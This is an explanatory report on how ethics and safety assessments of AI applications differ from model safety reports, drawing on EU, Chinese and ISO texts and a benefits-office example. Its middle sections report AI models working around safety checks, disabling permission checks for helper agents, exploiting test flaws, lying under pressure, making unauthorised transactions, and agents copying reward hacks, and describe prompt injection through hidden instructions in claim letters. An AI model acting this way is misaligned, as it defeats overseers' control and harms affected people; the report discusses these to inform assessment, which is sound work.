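# What an ethics and safety assessment of an AI application should contain, and how it differs from a model safety report

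## Models, applications and who answers for them

An ethics and safety assessment of an AI application (an "application assessment" for short) is a documented study of how one use of AI affects people and society, and of the measures the organisation behind it takes. A hospital might write one before it lets software sort referral letters, or a bank before it lets software screen loan requests. Developers of AI models publish a different document, the model safety report, which covers what a model can do, how it behaved in tests and which safeguards the developer added. The two are easy to confuse because the application runs on the model that the report describes. An office that buys access to a well-documented model can easily assume that the developer has already assessed the application.

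### One model, two uses

A model is the trained AI component, which takes in text or images and produces text, images or a score. An AI application is a model put to a particular use, together with its instructions, data sources, tools, interface, staff and procedures. EU law makes nearly the same distinction. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) notes that, under recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface. An application is broader than the Act's "AI system" because it also includes staff and their procedures.

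Suppose a company offers a tool that shortens recipes for cooks, and a benefits office uses the same model to shorten claimants' letters so that a caseworker can read half a page instead of four. In both applications, the model omits an important line from one summary in every 200. A model safety report could state that rate correctly.

The office makes a twentieth as many errors as the recipe helper but does far more harm. The recipe helper shortens 20,000 recipes a week and drops a line from 100 of them. Usually the missing line is the salt, and the cook tastes the soup and adds some. The office shortens 1,000 letters a week and drops a line from five of them. That line might be the one in which the claimant mentions caring for a disabled child, in which case the caseworker never learns of the child and awards too little. The claimant does not know that the letter was summarised, and the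 decision that arrives weeks later does not show where it went wrong.

The difference lies in the circumstances around the model: who reads the output, whether the person harmed by an error can notice it, how long a correction takes, and what that person lives on in the meantime. Testing the model alone will not reveal these things. The recipe helper also needs careful assessment, because if the missing line is the warning about peanuts, the error can kill someone. An assessor would only think of that risk by considering how people use the recipes in their kitchens.

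China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes the country's cybersecurity standards, sorts risks similarly in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Inherent risks, such as fabricated output, come from defects in the model, its data or its computing environment. Application risks come from how people use or abuse the technology. Secondary risks affect social structure, the natural environment, culture and ethical norms. The dropped line starts as a defect of the model, but how much it matters depends on the application.

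### Who is who

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. A user is a person who operates it. An affected person is anyone the application affects, whether or not they use it. The model developer makes the model on which the system is built. The AI Act also calls this developer a provider, but of a model rather than a system.

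| Role | Recipe helper | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | An AI company | The same AI company |
| Provider | The cooking company | A software firm that sells the letter tool |
| Deployer | The cooking company, which also runs the service | The benefits office |
| User | The cook | The caseworker |
| Affected person | The cook and whoever eats the meal | The claimant, the claimant's household, the caseworker |

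The cooking company fills two rows, which is common. If the benefits office had its own technicians build the letter tool on a rented model, it too would be both provider and deployer. The Act allows for this, since the definition of "putting into service" in the European Commission's *Article 3* includes supply "for own use". An AI company that sells an assistant under its own name and also uses it to screen its own job applicants is model developer, provider and deployer.

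Roles can also change after the purchase. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps six kinds of actor under the Act, including importers and distributors, and how their roles can change. An office that buys a general chat assistant to draft emails and then uses it to judge benefit claims can legally become the provider of a high-risk system, even if nobody there has written any code.

It matters who holds which role mostly because each party knows and controls different things. The model developer can measure how often summaries omit a line. The software firm decides whether the caseworker's screen shows the original letter beside the summary. Only the office knows that a caseworker has six minutes per claim, and only it can extend that to ten. If the software firm writes the assessment alone, it will have to guess how much time caseworkers have.

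The claimant is the easiest party to forget. TC260 addresses its guidance on AI ethics to application developers, service providers and users. A claimant whose letter goes through the tool is none of these, although the guidance does call for attention to vulnerable groups. International standards bodies use a wider category, the "interested party", which covers people and organisations that can affect a decision, be affected by it, or perceive themselves to be affected. Including the last group is useful because a claimant who wrongly believes that a machine refused the claim still has a grievance, which the office has to answer.

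### What counts as an assessment

That definition comes from *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The draft describes an AI system impact assessment as a "formal, documented process" in which an organisation that develops, provides or uses AI products or services considers their impacts on individuals, groups and societies.

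The wording refers to impacts on other people, so an impact assessment has to record the five underpaid claimants as five households short of money. An ordinary business risk assessment would record them as a possible lawsuit or bad publicity. The verb "consider" is weak, because an organisation could consider an impact carefully, record it and change nothing. A full application assessment therefore also covers the measures taken in response.

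ISO/IEC also define the two terms that determine what assessors must examine. Intended use is the use the system was designed for. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". According to a note, "users" here means all types of users, including children, elderly people and people with disabilities.

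In the benefits office, the application is intended to help a caseworker who also looks at the letter. The foreseeable misuse is that a caseworker with forty letters waiting stops opening them. The caseworker means no harm, but anyone who has worked in a busy office could predict this, so the assessment has to address it. An instruction in the manual to read the original letters is probably not enough.

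The AI Act's definitions differ from the ISO/IEC ones in ways that can change an assessment's result. Under the Act, "intended purpose" depends on what the provider states, including in promotional and sales materials, according to the European Commission's text of the definition. A brochure that advertises decisions in seconds therefore widens the intended purpose, even if the engineers had a narrower one in mind. On misuse, *Article 3* refers to "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" and does not restrict this to intended users. A fraudster who hides instructions to the model inside a claim letter is unlikely to count as an intended user of the letter tool, so this trick falls outside the ISO/IEC definition, read strictly, but inside the Act's. An assessment should cover it under either definition.

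### Two lines of descent

The application assessment grew out of environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study how proposed actions would affect the human environment. Privacy impact assessments have been in use since the mid-1990s, as Mantelero recounts. In 2011, the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights gave companies a framework for assessing their effects on human rights. Mantelero writes that companies mostly used human rights assessments after a crisis had broken out, and could choose which of the proposed remedies to adopt.

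Reisman, Schultz and colleagues applied the idea to software in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018). Writing for the AI Now Institute in New York, they proposed that public agencies assess an automated decision system before acquiring it, disclose the assessment, take public comments, give outside researchers access and offer people a way to challenge a bad assessment or a harmful use. Their main change was to make the process public. They noted that data protection impact assessments under European law had no comparable public disclosure and no built-in review by outside researchers.

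They also wanted the duty to apply however an agency acquired its software. They cited Palantir, a data analysis company that had given the New Orleans police free use of its platform, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. After the arrangement became public, the mayor's office declined to renew it.

Governments and companies adopted the proposal only in part. By 2021, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Canada's government required a checklist-style version from its agencies, and Facebook and Google were commissioning human rights assessments of their products. A 2019 bill in the US Congress would have required companies with many users to do impact assessments. The EU's AI Act of 2024 created the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which certain deployers of high-risk systems must carry out.

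The model safety report has a separate and shorter history. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a record of one or two pages accompany every released model. The proposal responded to cases such as commercial face recognition, where the worst errors affected groups such as darker-skinned women and were discovered only after the systems were in use. A model card has nine sections, including intended use, metrics, training data and ethical considerations, and it breaks test results down by group. One entry, which lists unsuitable uses, was inspired by the warning labels on food and toys.

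"Model Cards for Model Reporting" included two sample cards, one for a detector of smiling faces and one for a detector of toxic comments. Such models have few uses, so a developer can list them on a page and come close to describing the application. A general model has thousands of uses, and no developer can list every place where people will use it, such as kitchens and benefits offices. As models became more general, the model card grew into the system card, such as the one OpenAI published for GPT-4 in March 2023. System cards can now run past a hundred pages, but most of those pages describe the model, and very few cover any particular setting where it is used.

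Mitchell and colleagues thought that people affected by a model might use its card, even to pursue remedies. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays the concern that such documents serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by the model's outputs. A model card would probably be of little help to a claimant, who needs to know that the office uses a summary tool at all, because the card has no place for that information.

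Researchers still treat the two tasks separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, lists evaluating systems and assessing their downstream impact under different headings.

### Where "ethics-safety" comes from

The current form of the combined ethics and safety assessment comes from China. On 19 May 2026, TC260 issued guideline TC260-005, *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, which is a reference document rather than a law. *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) reports that the drafters included Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and the AI company DeepSeek.

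The Chinese term is 伦理安全, which joins the words for "ethics" and "safety". Because 安全 can also mean "security", English translations vary. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026), which describes the April draft of the same text, uses "ethical security". The expression dates back to at least 2021, when SESEC, a European-funded project that follows Chinese standards, reported on an earlier guideline from the same committee about the "ethical security risks" of AI.

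What does the compound cover? TC260 lists six kinds of effect in its own commentary, which appears in English in SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026):

- loss of human control
- disruption of public order
- overreliance on AI and disconnection
- prejudice and social polarisation
- violations of personal safety and privacy
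- strain on the environment

The five risk categories that Digital Policy Alert records for the draft do not include the environment. The draft also puts national interest and social order before individual well-being, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026). European assessments start from individual rights, so an assessor who works from both traditions will sometimes have to choose between them.

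In practice, it helps to consider ethics and safety separately. Ethics covers fairness, autonomy, dignity and social effects. In the benefits office, fairness is at stake if letters with poor grammar lose more lines than letters with good grammar. Autonomy is at stake if caseworkers can no longer form their own view of a claim. Mok (2026), in *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, renders the Chinese guidance on this as "human judgment should be retained". Dignity is at stake when a claimant cannot reach a person to explain an illness. Social effects include lost jobs and lost trust in the office.

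Safety covers injury, such as a claimant going without medicine because a payment fell short; failure, such as the system being down on the day payments are due; and misuse, such as a caseworker no longer opening letters. Safety and ethics overlap. Dropping a line from a letter is a failure, and it is also unfair if it happens more often to people writing in a second language. It matters little which heading assessors file this under, provided they look for both problems. Engineers working alone may well find the failure but miss that it affects some people more than others.

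Ethics also raises the question of whether to use AI for the task at all. In UNESCO's account of AI ethics, reproduced in UN India's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ethical reflection gives societies a basis "to accept or reject AI technologies". Reisman and colleagues also wanted communities to be able to judge whether a system's use was acceptable anywhere. An assessment that can only end in approval, with more or fewer conditions, leaves this question out.

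### The seven parts

An application assessment has seven parts, and the organisation works through them in this order:

1. The assessors set the scope and describe the scenario of use, down to who reads the output and what that person does next.
2. They identify the people affected, including those who never use the application, and test what it does to them.
3. They grade the risk, and the risk grade decides how strict the measures and approvals must be.
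4. They choose control measures, check that these work, and state the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the measures work as well as tests have shown.
5. They prepare the emergency response, so that staff know who can stop the application, how the work continues without it and who puts the harm right.
6. They set up records from which someone outside the team can trace a decision back to its inputs, the version of the model and the person responsible.
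7. They monitor the application until the organisation retires it, and name in advance the reassessment triggers, meaning the changes or events that reopen the assessment.

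## Reading a model safety report: what carries over and what does not

By the time an organisation starts on these seven parts, the model's developer has often published a long safety report. Some of that report can go into the assessment unchanged, some needs a new test first, and several things the assessment needs are missing from it. Going through one report makes it easier to tell these apart.

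The AI company Anthropic published a model safety report, *System Card* (2026), for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. It runs to more than 200 pages and covers a single model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations. The card is now one version old, because Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the newer card part by part in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and most of the parts have kept their names and numbers.

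### What a system card contains

The capability tests measure how well the model does useful work. Anthropic's tests cover programming, office documents, legal work, health questions and much else. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benefits office would probably look at these results first, but none of the benchmarks measures how well the model summarises claimants' letters.

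The dangerous-capability tests measure whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic wants to know whether the model could significantly help a person with basic scientific training make and use a known weapon, and whether it could replace one of the few leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Experts in virology and chemical defence planned catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. The company treats the model as able to help with known weapons, but judges that it cannot replace the specialists. Other tests cover cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

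Refusal tests check whether a model helps with harmful requests and whether it refuses harmless ones. When Anthropic sent Fable harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, the model refused none of them when it had no standing instructions and 0.34% on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. In tests of longer conversations, another Claude model plays the user.

The card's test of demographic bias, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, uses questions about very short stories. In one story, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the question is which of them was forgetful. The right answer is "unknown" unless the story includes evidence that one of them was. The model correctly answered all of the ambiguous questions and 89.9% of those where the story contains the answer.

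Alignment findings concern whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend, especially when it works with little supervision. Anthropic found that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5. It is also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often complies with instructions to assert something false when the lie seems harmless. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored internally, the model worked around safety checks or broken permission controls, or started helper agents with permission checks off. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached.

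The main safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that check requests and block dangerous ones. Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers to be cautious, so they also block some harmless requests. In the company's products, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can then answer instead of Fable. The other safeguards include access controls, rewards for people who report ways around the classifiers, and protection against theft of the model.

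In its release decision, Anthropic judged the remaining catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons low but not negligible. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, and released Fable with the previous version's biological safeguards. The company ran most of the tests itself, and not everyone accepts its reasoning. Mowshowitz's review of the newer card covers the part about AI that automates research under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Even an undisputed release decision settles only whether the public may have the model. An office must still decide for itself whether to use the model on benefit claims.

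### What the EU and California require

Developers choose much of this layout themselves, but two sets of rules now shape it. One is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, which is voluntary. Developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It concentrates on four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over AI; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

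Under the Code, a developer writes a Safety and Security Framework, which is its general plan, and then a Safety and Security Model Report for each model. The Model Report describes the model and its behaviour, explains how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the systemic risks and why it decided to release the model, and includes any reports from outside evaluators. The developer sends the report to the EU's AI Office. It has to publish only a summary, and only as far as the public needs one to assess or reduce those risks, so a deployer may never see the full text.

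The Code also requires the developer to assign responsibility for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. All four are within the model developer's organisation, so the benefits office still has to decide who is responsible for the letter tool.

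California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. With each new model they must also publish a report that states the model's intended uses, restrictions on its use and the languages it supports, and summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The intended uses and restrictions will be the most useful parts for a deployer. The risk assessments concern much larger harms than underpaying five households a week. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for a catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they consider consistent with the Californian definition.

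### What a deployer can use

The table sorts the contents of a model safety report for the benefits office, and adds what the office will not find there.

| Subject | Usable by the deployer? | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| Use restrictions | As it stands | Checks whether the developer allows use in benefit decisions, and on what conditions |
| Known weaknesses | As it stands | Adds the relevant ones to its list of possible failures |
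| Weapons tests and limits | As it stands | Cites them and does not repeat them |
| Accuracy | After a new test | Counts the important lines missing from summaries of old letters |
| Bias | After a new test | Compares letters with good and poor grammar |
| Refusals | After a new test | Checks that letters mentioning abuse or suicide still get a summary |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | After a new test | Plants instructions in test letters |
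| Behaviour of agents | After a new test | Runs the whole tool with its real permissions |
| Affected people | Absent | Identifies claimants and their households |
| Local procedure | Absent | Describes what a caseworker does in six minutes |
| Staff behaviour | Absent | Finds out whether caseworkers still open the letters |
| Complaints | Absent | Gives claimants a way to reach a person |
| Work without the tool | Absent | Decides who reads the letters when the system is down |

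Bad results carry over better than good ones. If the developer found that the model guesses when it should abstain, the office should expect the same until its own test shows otherwise. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than its predecessor on factual questions without access to sources, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A good result gives much less assurance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a test without failures does not establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings.

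The figures also need careful reading. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. An office that copied such a rate into its assessment would probably overstate the problem. GPT-6 Astra scores 68.2 on a test of answers for health professionals, or 64.7 once OpenAI corrects for the advantage that long answers have. OpenAI revised its health scores on 22 September, nearly three weeks after release, because it had set up the earlier test wrongly, so a hospital that copied the scores in the first week would have recorded the wrong ones.

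### Why good results do not carry over

Changing a model's instructions can make a large difference to its behavior. Anthropic tested long conversations about suicide and self-harm with and without the standing instructions it uses on claude.ai. The model behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations without them, give or take 14 percentage points, and in 94% with them, give or take 7. The instructions did not help in conversations about elections, where the figures were 90% without them and 88% with them. A charity that builds a helpline on the model will write its own instructions, so it cannot rely on either self-harm figure. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress.

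OpenAI saw a similar effect in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. Its older model GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0%, which fell to 7.4% with a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. The UK government's AI Security Institute found the same kind of sensitivity in GPT-6 Astra, using hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

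Documents from outside bring a different problem, because their writers can put instructions to the model in them. The fraudster who hides instructions in a claim letter is using prompt injection, in which text the model was only supposed to read changes what it does. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted such attacks 99.79% of the time. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that an attacker given 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases. Both figures can be right, but Gray Swan's test is closer to the situation of a fraudster who can send fifteen letters, though neither test used claim letters. Documents can also do harm without an attacker. If the letter tool looks up benefit rates and finds last year's table, even an excellent model may repeat the old rates.

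Tools change the harm a model's failure can cause. A summarising model might leave out a line, but if it can also operate the payment system, it might pay the wrong person. Refusal results suggest that a model may also behave differently when it has tools. In a chat, Anthropic's model responded harmlessly to 99.67% of forbidden requests about elections. When it could operate a computer, it refused 85.71% of harmful tasks, such as unauthorised data collection. The two tests used different requests, so tools may explain only part of the gap. Even so, an office that plans to connect the model to its payment system should not rely on the chat figure.

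The published evidence on languages is thin. Anthropic acknowledges that output quality varies by language, and ran its refusal tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but not in Spanish or German. The card gives one combined rate for harmless requests, and an average over seven languages can hide poor results in one of them. If a tenth of the office's letters are in Polish, the office has to run its own tests in Polish.

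The same model can also serve two users quite differently. In the weapons tests, two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third gave it a zero. Three people are too few for a statistic, but across the whole exercise Anthropic noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while those who did not tended to carry them forward. Similarly, an experienced caseworker may be more likely than a new colleague to notice that a summary leaves out the claimant's rent.

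Models sometimes notice that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to replay 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff, and the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them. The rate was 0.76% when several models did the original work. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in about half of its samples at the model's highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

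### Several agents together

Testing a model alone can also miss what happens when several copies work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents had to solve programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

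Among agents working alone, 7% cheated in this way. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule were the same. When the instructions for agents working alone included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence.

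An AI reviewer did less to prevent cheating than one might expect. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though that cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after a second.

Suppose the benefits office uses a group of agents to summarise letters, and an automatic check accepts any summary with a line about income. The agents might learn from each other's accepted summaries to write "income unclear" without looking further. Nobody has tested this. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so we can't use the 94% to predict what would happen with letters. But it is a good reason to test the agents together,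 with the real check in place.

### What is better tested once

Deployers don't need to repeat every test, because some hazards hardly depend on the application. Instructions for making a nerve agent are as dangerous from a recipe helper as from a chemistry assistant, and the model developer can block them once for both.

Deployers also lack the means to repeat such tests. Anthropic did much of its weapons testing on a version of the model without the usual safeguards. A benefits office cannot get that version and should not have it. Anthropic also brought in specialists in virology and chemical defence, and for one biological design task it could compare the model with 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. If thousands of deployers tried this, the results would be worse and dangerous material would spread further. The office should cite the developer's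 tests and say who ran them, rather than try to repeat them.

Improvements to the model can also protect people in many applications at once. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8% without the written policy on when to ask the user, slightly lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol's rate with the policy. Comparisons like this can help an office choose a model, even if the rates would be different in its own work. Rankings are not entirely reliable either. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another team that found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

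The deployer has to check for side effects of the developer's limits. A hospital laboratory that works with dangerous viruses may find that a classifier blocks its ordinary questions, or that an older model answers them instead. The laboratory can test for this with a few dozen of its own questions, without a weapons expert.

### What to ask for in writing

The benefits office will often have no contract with the model developer. It should put its questions to the software firm that sells the letter tool, and the firm should pass on those it cannot answer:

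- Which model and version does the tool use, with which safeguards, and can another model ever answer in its place?
- What standing instructions does the tool give the model, and may the office read them?
- Which of the developer's published results come from a set-up like this one, and which from the bare model?
- Which known weaknesses could affect summaries of letters?
- Do the developer's terms allow use in benefit decisions, and on what conditions?
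- What has the firm tested itself, on how many letters, and with what results in each language?
- May the office run its own tests, including attempts to mislead the tool, and keep the records?
- How soon will the firm tell the office about a new model version, a corrected test result or a serious incident?

Written answers are more useful than a sales call because the office can keep them on file. "We don't know" is useful too. If the firm has never tested letters in Polish, the office can record that and test a hundred of them before a caseworker relies on the summaries.

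## The laws and standards that ask for an application assessment

The benefits office also has to find out whether the law requires it to write an assessment, which depends on the country, who runs the application and the date. In the EU, the duty begins on 2 December 2027 and applies to fewer organisations than one might expect. China has issued more detailed texts, but much of their content is advice. The international standard is voluntary, although a customer can require it by contract. None of these texts fully covers all seven parts of an assessment, so an office that does only what the law requires will produce an incomplete one.

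### Whom Article 27 of the AI Act binds

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, which establishes the FRIA, applies to the high-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring, education, policing and decisions on public benefits. It exempts critical infrastructure, which is also in that annex. Three groups of deployers must carry out a FRIA: public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

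The benefits office is a public body, and a bank that screens loan requests is in the third group. A private company that uses AI to screen its own job applicants is normally in none of the groups, even though the Act treats its hiring software as high-risk. Annex III does not mention recipes, so nobody in the EU has to write a FRIA about the cooking company's missing peanut warning.

The letter tool might also be exempt. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, and the software firm could argue that shortening letters qualifies. That argument looks weak if caseworkers read the summary instead of the letter, because the summary then determines what they know about the claim. The law firm Cooley notes that a provider relying on the exemption must still register the system in an EU database. The office should ask the firm in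 writing whether it considers the tool exempt, and why.

### What a FRIA contains

The amended text of the article, which appears in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, lists six elements. The benefits office might fill them in as follows:

- (a) The deployer's processes in which it will use the system. Letters arrive, the tool summarises them, and a caseworker has six minutes to decide each claim.
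- (b) The period and frequency of use. The office will summarise 1,000 letters a week for the two years of the contract.
- (c) The categories of people and groups likely to feel the effects. These are claimants and their households, including people who write in a second language.
- (d) The specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed. A summary might omit a disabled child, and the award would then be too small.
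- (e) Human oversight, according to the instructions for use. The office states when a caseworker must open the original letter.
- (f) The measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints. The office names who corrects a wrong payment and how a claimant can reach a person.

Element (d) draws on the provider's written information about the system, and element (e) on its instructions for use. If the provider has never thought about a caseworker with forty letters waiting, neither document will help with that problem, so the office has to add it from its own knowledge.

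The office must complete the assessment before it first uses the system, and update it when any of the six elements changes. It must then notify the national market surveillance authority of the results, unless an Article 46 exception applies, such as for an urgent threat to public security. The office does not need the authority's approval to start using the system. Article 27 does not require the office to publish the assessment, but under the Act's 2024 text, public authorities enter a summary of the findings in the EU database.

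The Act does little to punish an office that skips the assessment required by Article 27. Article 99, which sets the fines, covers the deployer's duties under Article 26 but does not mention Article 27, so a penalty would have to come from national law.

### What an office may reuse

In "similar cases", a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment by the provider. This is sensible when ten offices buy the same letter tool, because it saves them from describing the same software ten times. But the article does not define "similar cases", and an office that gives caseworkers fifteen minutes per claim differs from one that gives them six, even if the software is identical. Elements (a), (b), (e) and (f) cover the deployer's own work, so each office should probably write its own and borrow only from (c) and (d).

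The office can also reuse its data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires a DPIA before an organisation processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The original AI Act said the FRIA had to "complement" the DPIA but didn't explain how. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) settled this in July. Where the DPIA already meets an obligation in Article 27, the deployer may now refer to the relevant section of the DPIA or copy it into the FRIA.

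Pandit and Rintamäki (2025), in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, treated the FRIA and the DPIA as sets of information and aligned them so that software could reuse answers from one in the other. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, already combines the two in a 64-page form. It opens with a single description of the data, the AI system and the organisations involved, followed by long parts that only the DPIA needs, on matters such as the legal basis for using the data and people's right to correct it. On 14 April 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published its own draft DPIA form, as reported in A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (2026).

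For the letter tool, the assessment can reuse the DPIA's description of the data, which should already record that the letters contain health information and who may see them. But copying the DPIA alone could leave out the main risk, which is that caseworkers have stopped opening the letters. The DPIA may not mention this because it does not look like a privacy problem.

### The date and the draft template

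The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. The July regulation postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with the Act's other rules for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* also gives the new date.

Cooley's timetable lists a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. In the Act's original wording, that was the final deadline for systems already on the market before the high-risk rules began to apply. A public body that buys a new tool in 2028 should not count on having until then. One that has used the same tool since 2026 might have until 2030, but should take legal advice before waiting that long.

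On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the template, a questionnaire that every deployer under Article 27 will have to fill in. The AI Office drew it up with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The questions follow the six elements, and a draft explanatory notice covers which deployers must do the assessment, when, and how their duty relates to the provider's. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers who wanted to try the draft on a system of their own had until 4 December to volunteer.

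Once the template is final, deployers must use it for the FRIA and send it to the authority, and the European Commission plans to offer it as an online tool. With a standard form, authorities can compare offices, and a small council does not need to hire a consultant to design its own. But staff may treat the assessment as finished once they have answered the last question. The six elements include no tests of the application and no records of individual decisions, so an office could answer every question and still not know how often the tool drops a line.

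An office can start collecting the facts for the six elements before the form is final. The law sets those elements, though the wording of the questions may change, and collecting the facts will take longer than filling in the form.

### Three Chinese texts

The ethics-safety guideline TC260-005 of May 2026 creates no new duties. It contains nine principles besides the six kinds of effect. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) lists the principles as human well-being, respect for life, fairness, appropriate management of risk, openness, privacy, human control, collaborative governance and shared benefits. Few people would object to any of them, so they are little help in settling arguments about a particular letter tool.

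The guideline advises application developers not to focus only on metrics, and to keep the application transparent, controllable and traceable. Service providers should guarantee a right to opt out, use as little data as possible and set up ways to intervene in an emergency. Users should use AI rationally, obey the law and protect themselves. The guideline also names five settings of special concern: life and health, social governance, news, knowledge production, and finance.

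The benefits office is closest to a service provider. If it followed the advice on opting out, a claimant could ask for a caseworker to read the whole letter, a choice Article 27 does not give. But the official interpretation contains no procedure, form or deadline for an assessment, so an office would have to work out how to turn the principles into a document.

The committee's draft general guide to AI application security, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (TC260, 2026), comes much closer to a procedure. The committee put it out for comment in January. It is for organisations in every industry, and its drafters included two large state banks, Huawei and Alibaba's cloud company. It divides the life of an application into seven stages: planning, design and development, verification, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuing evaluation, and retirement.

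Most of the assessment happens in the planning stage. The organisation first considers the application's ethical, economic and social effects, and judges whether using AI is necessary and reasonable. It then identifies the risks and gives the application one of five grades. After that it chooses security measures, writes monitoring and emergency plans, names the person who is primarily responsible, and arranges to record important decisions such as the choice of model.

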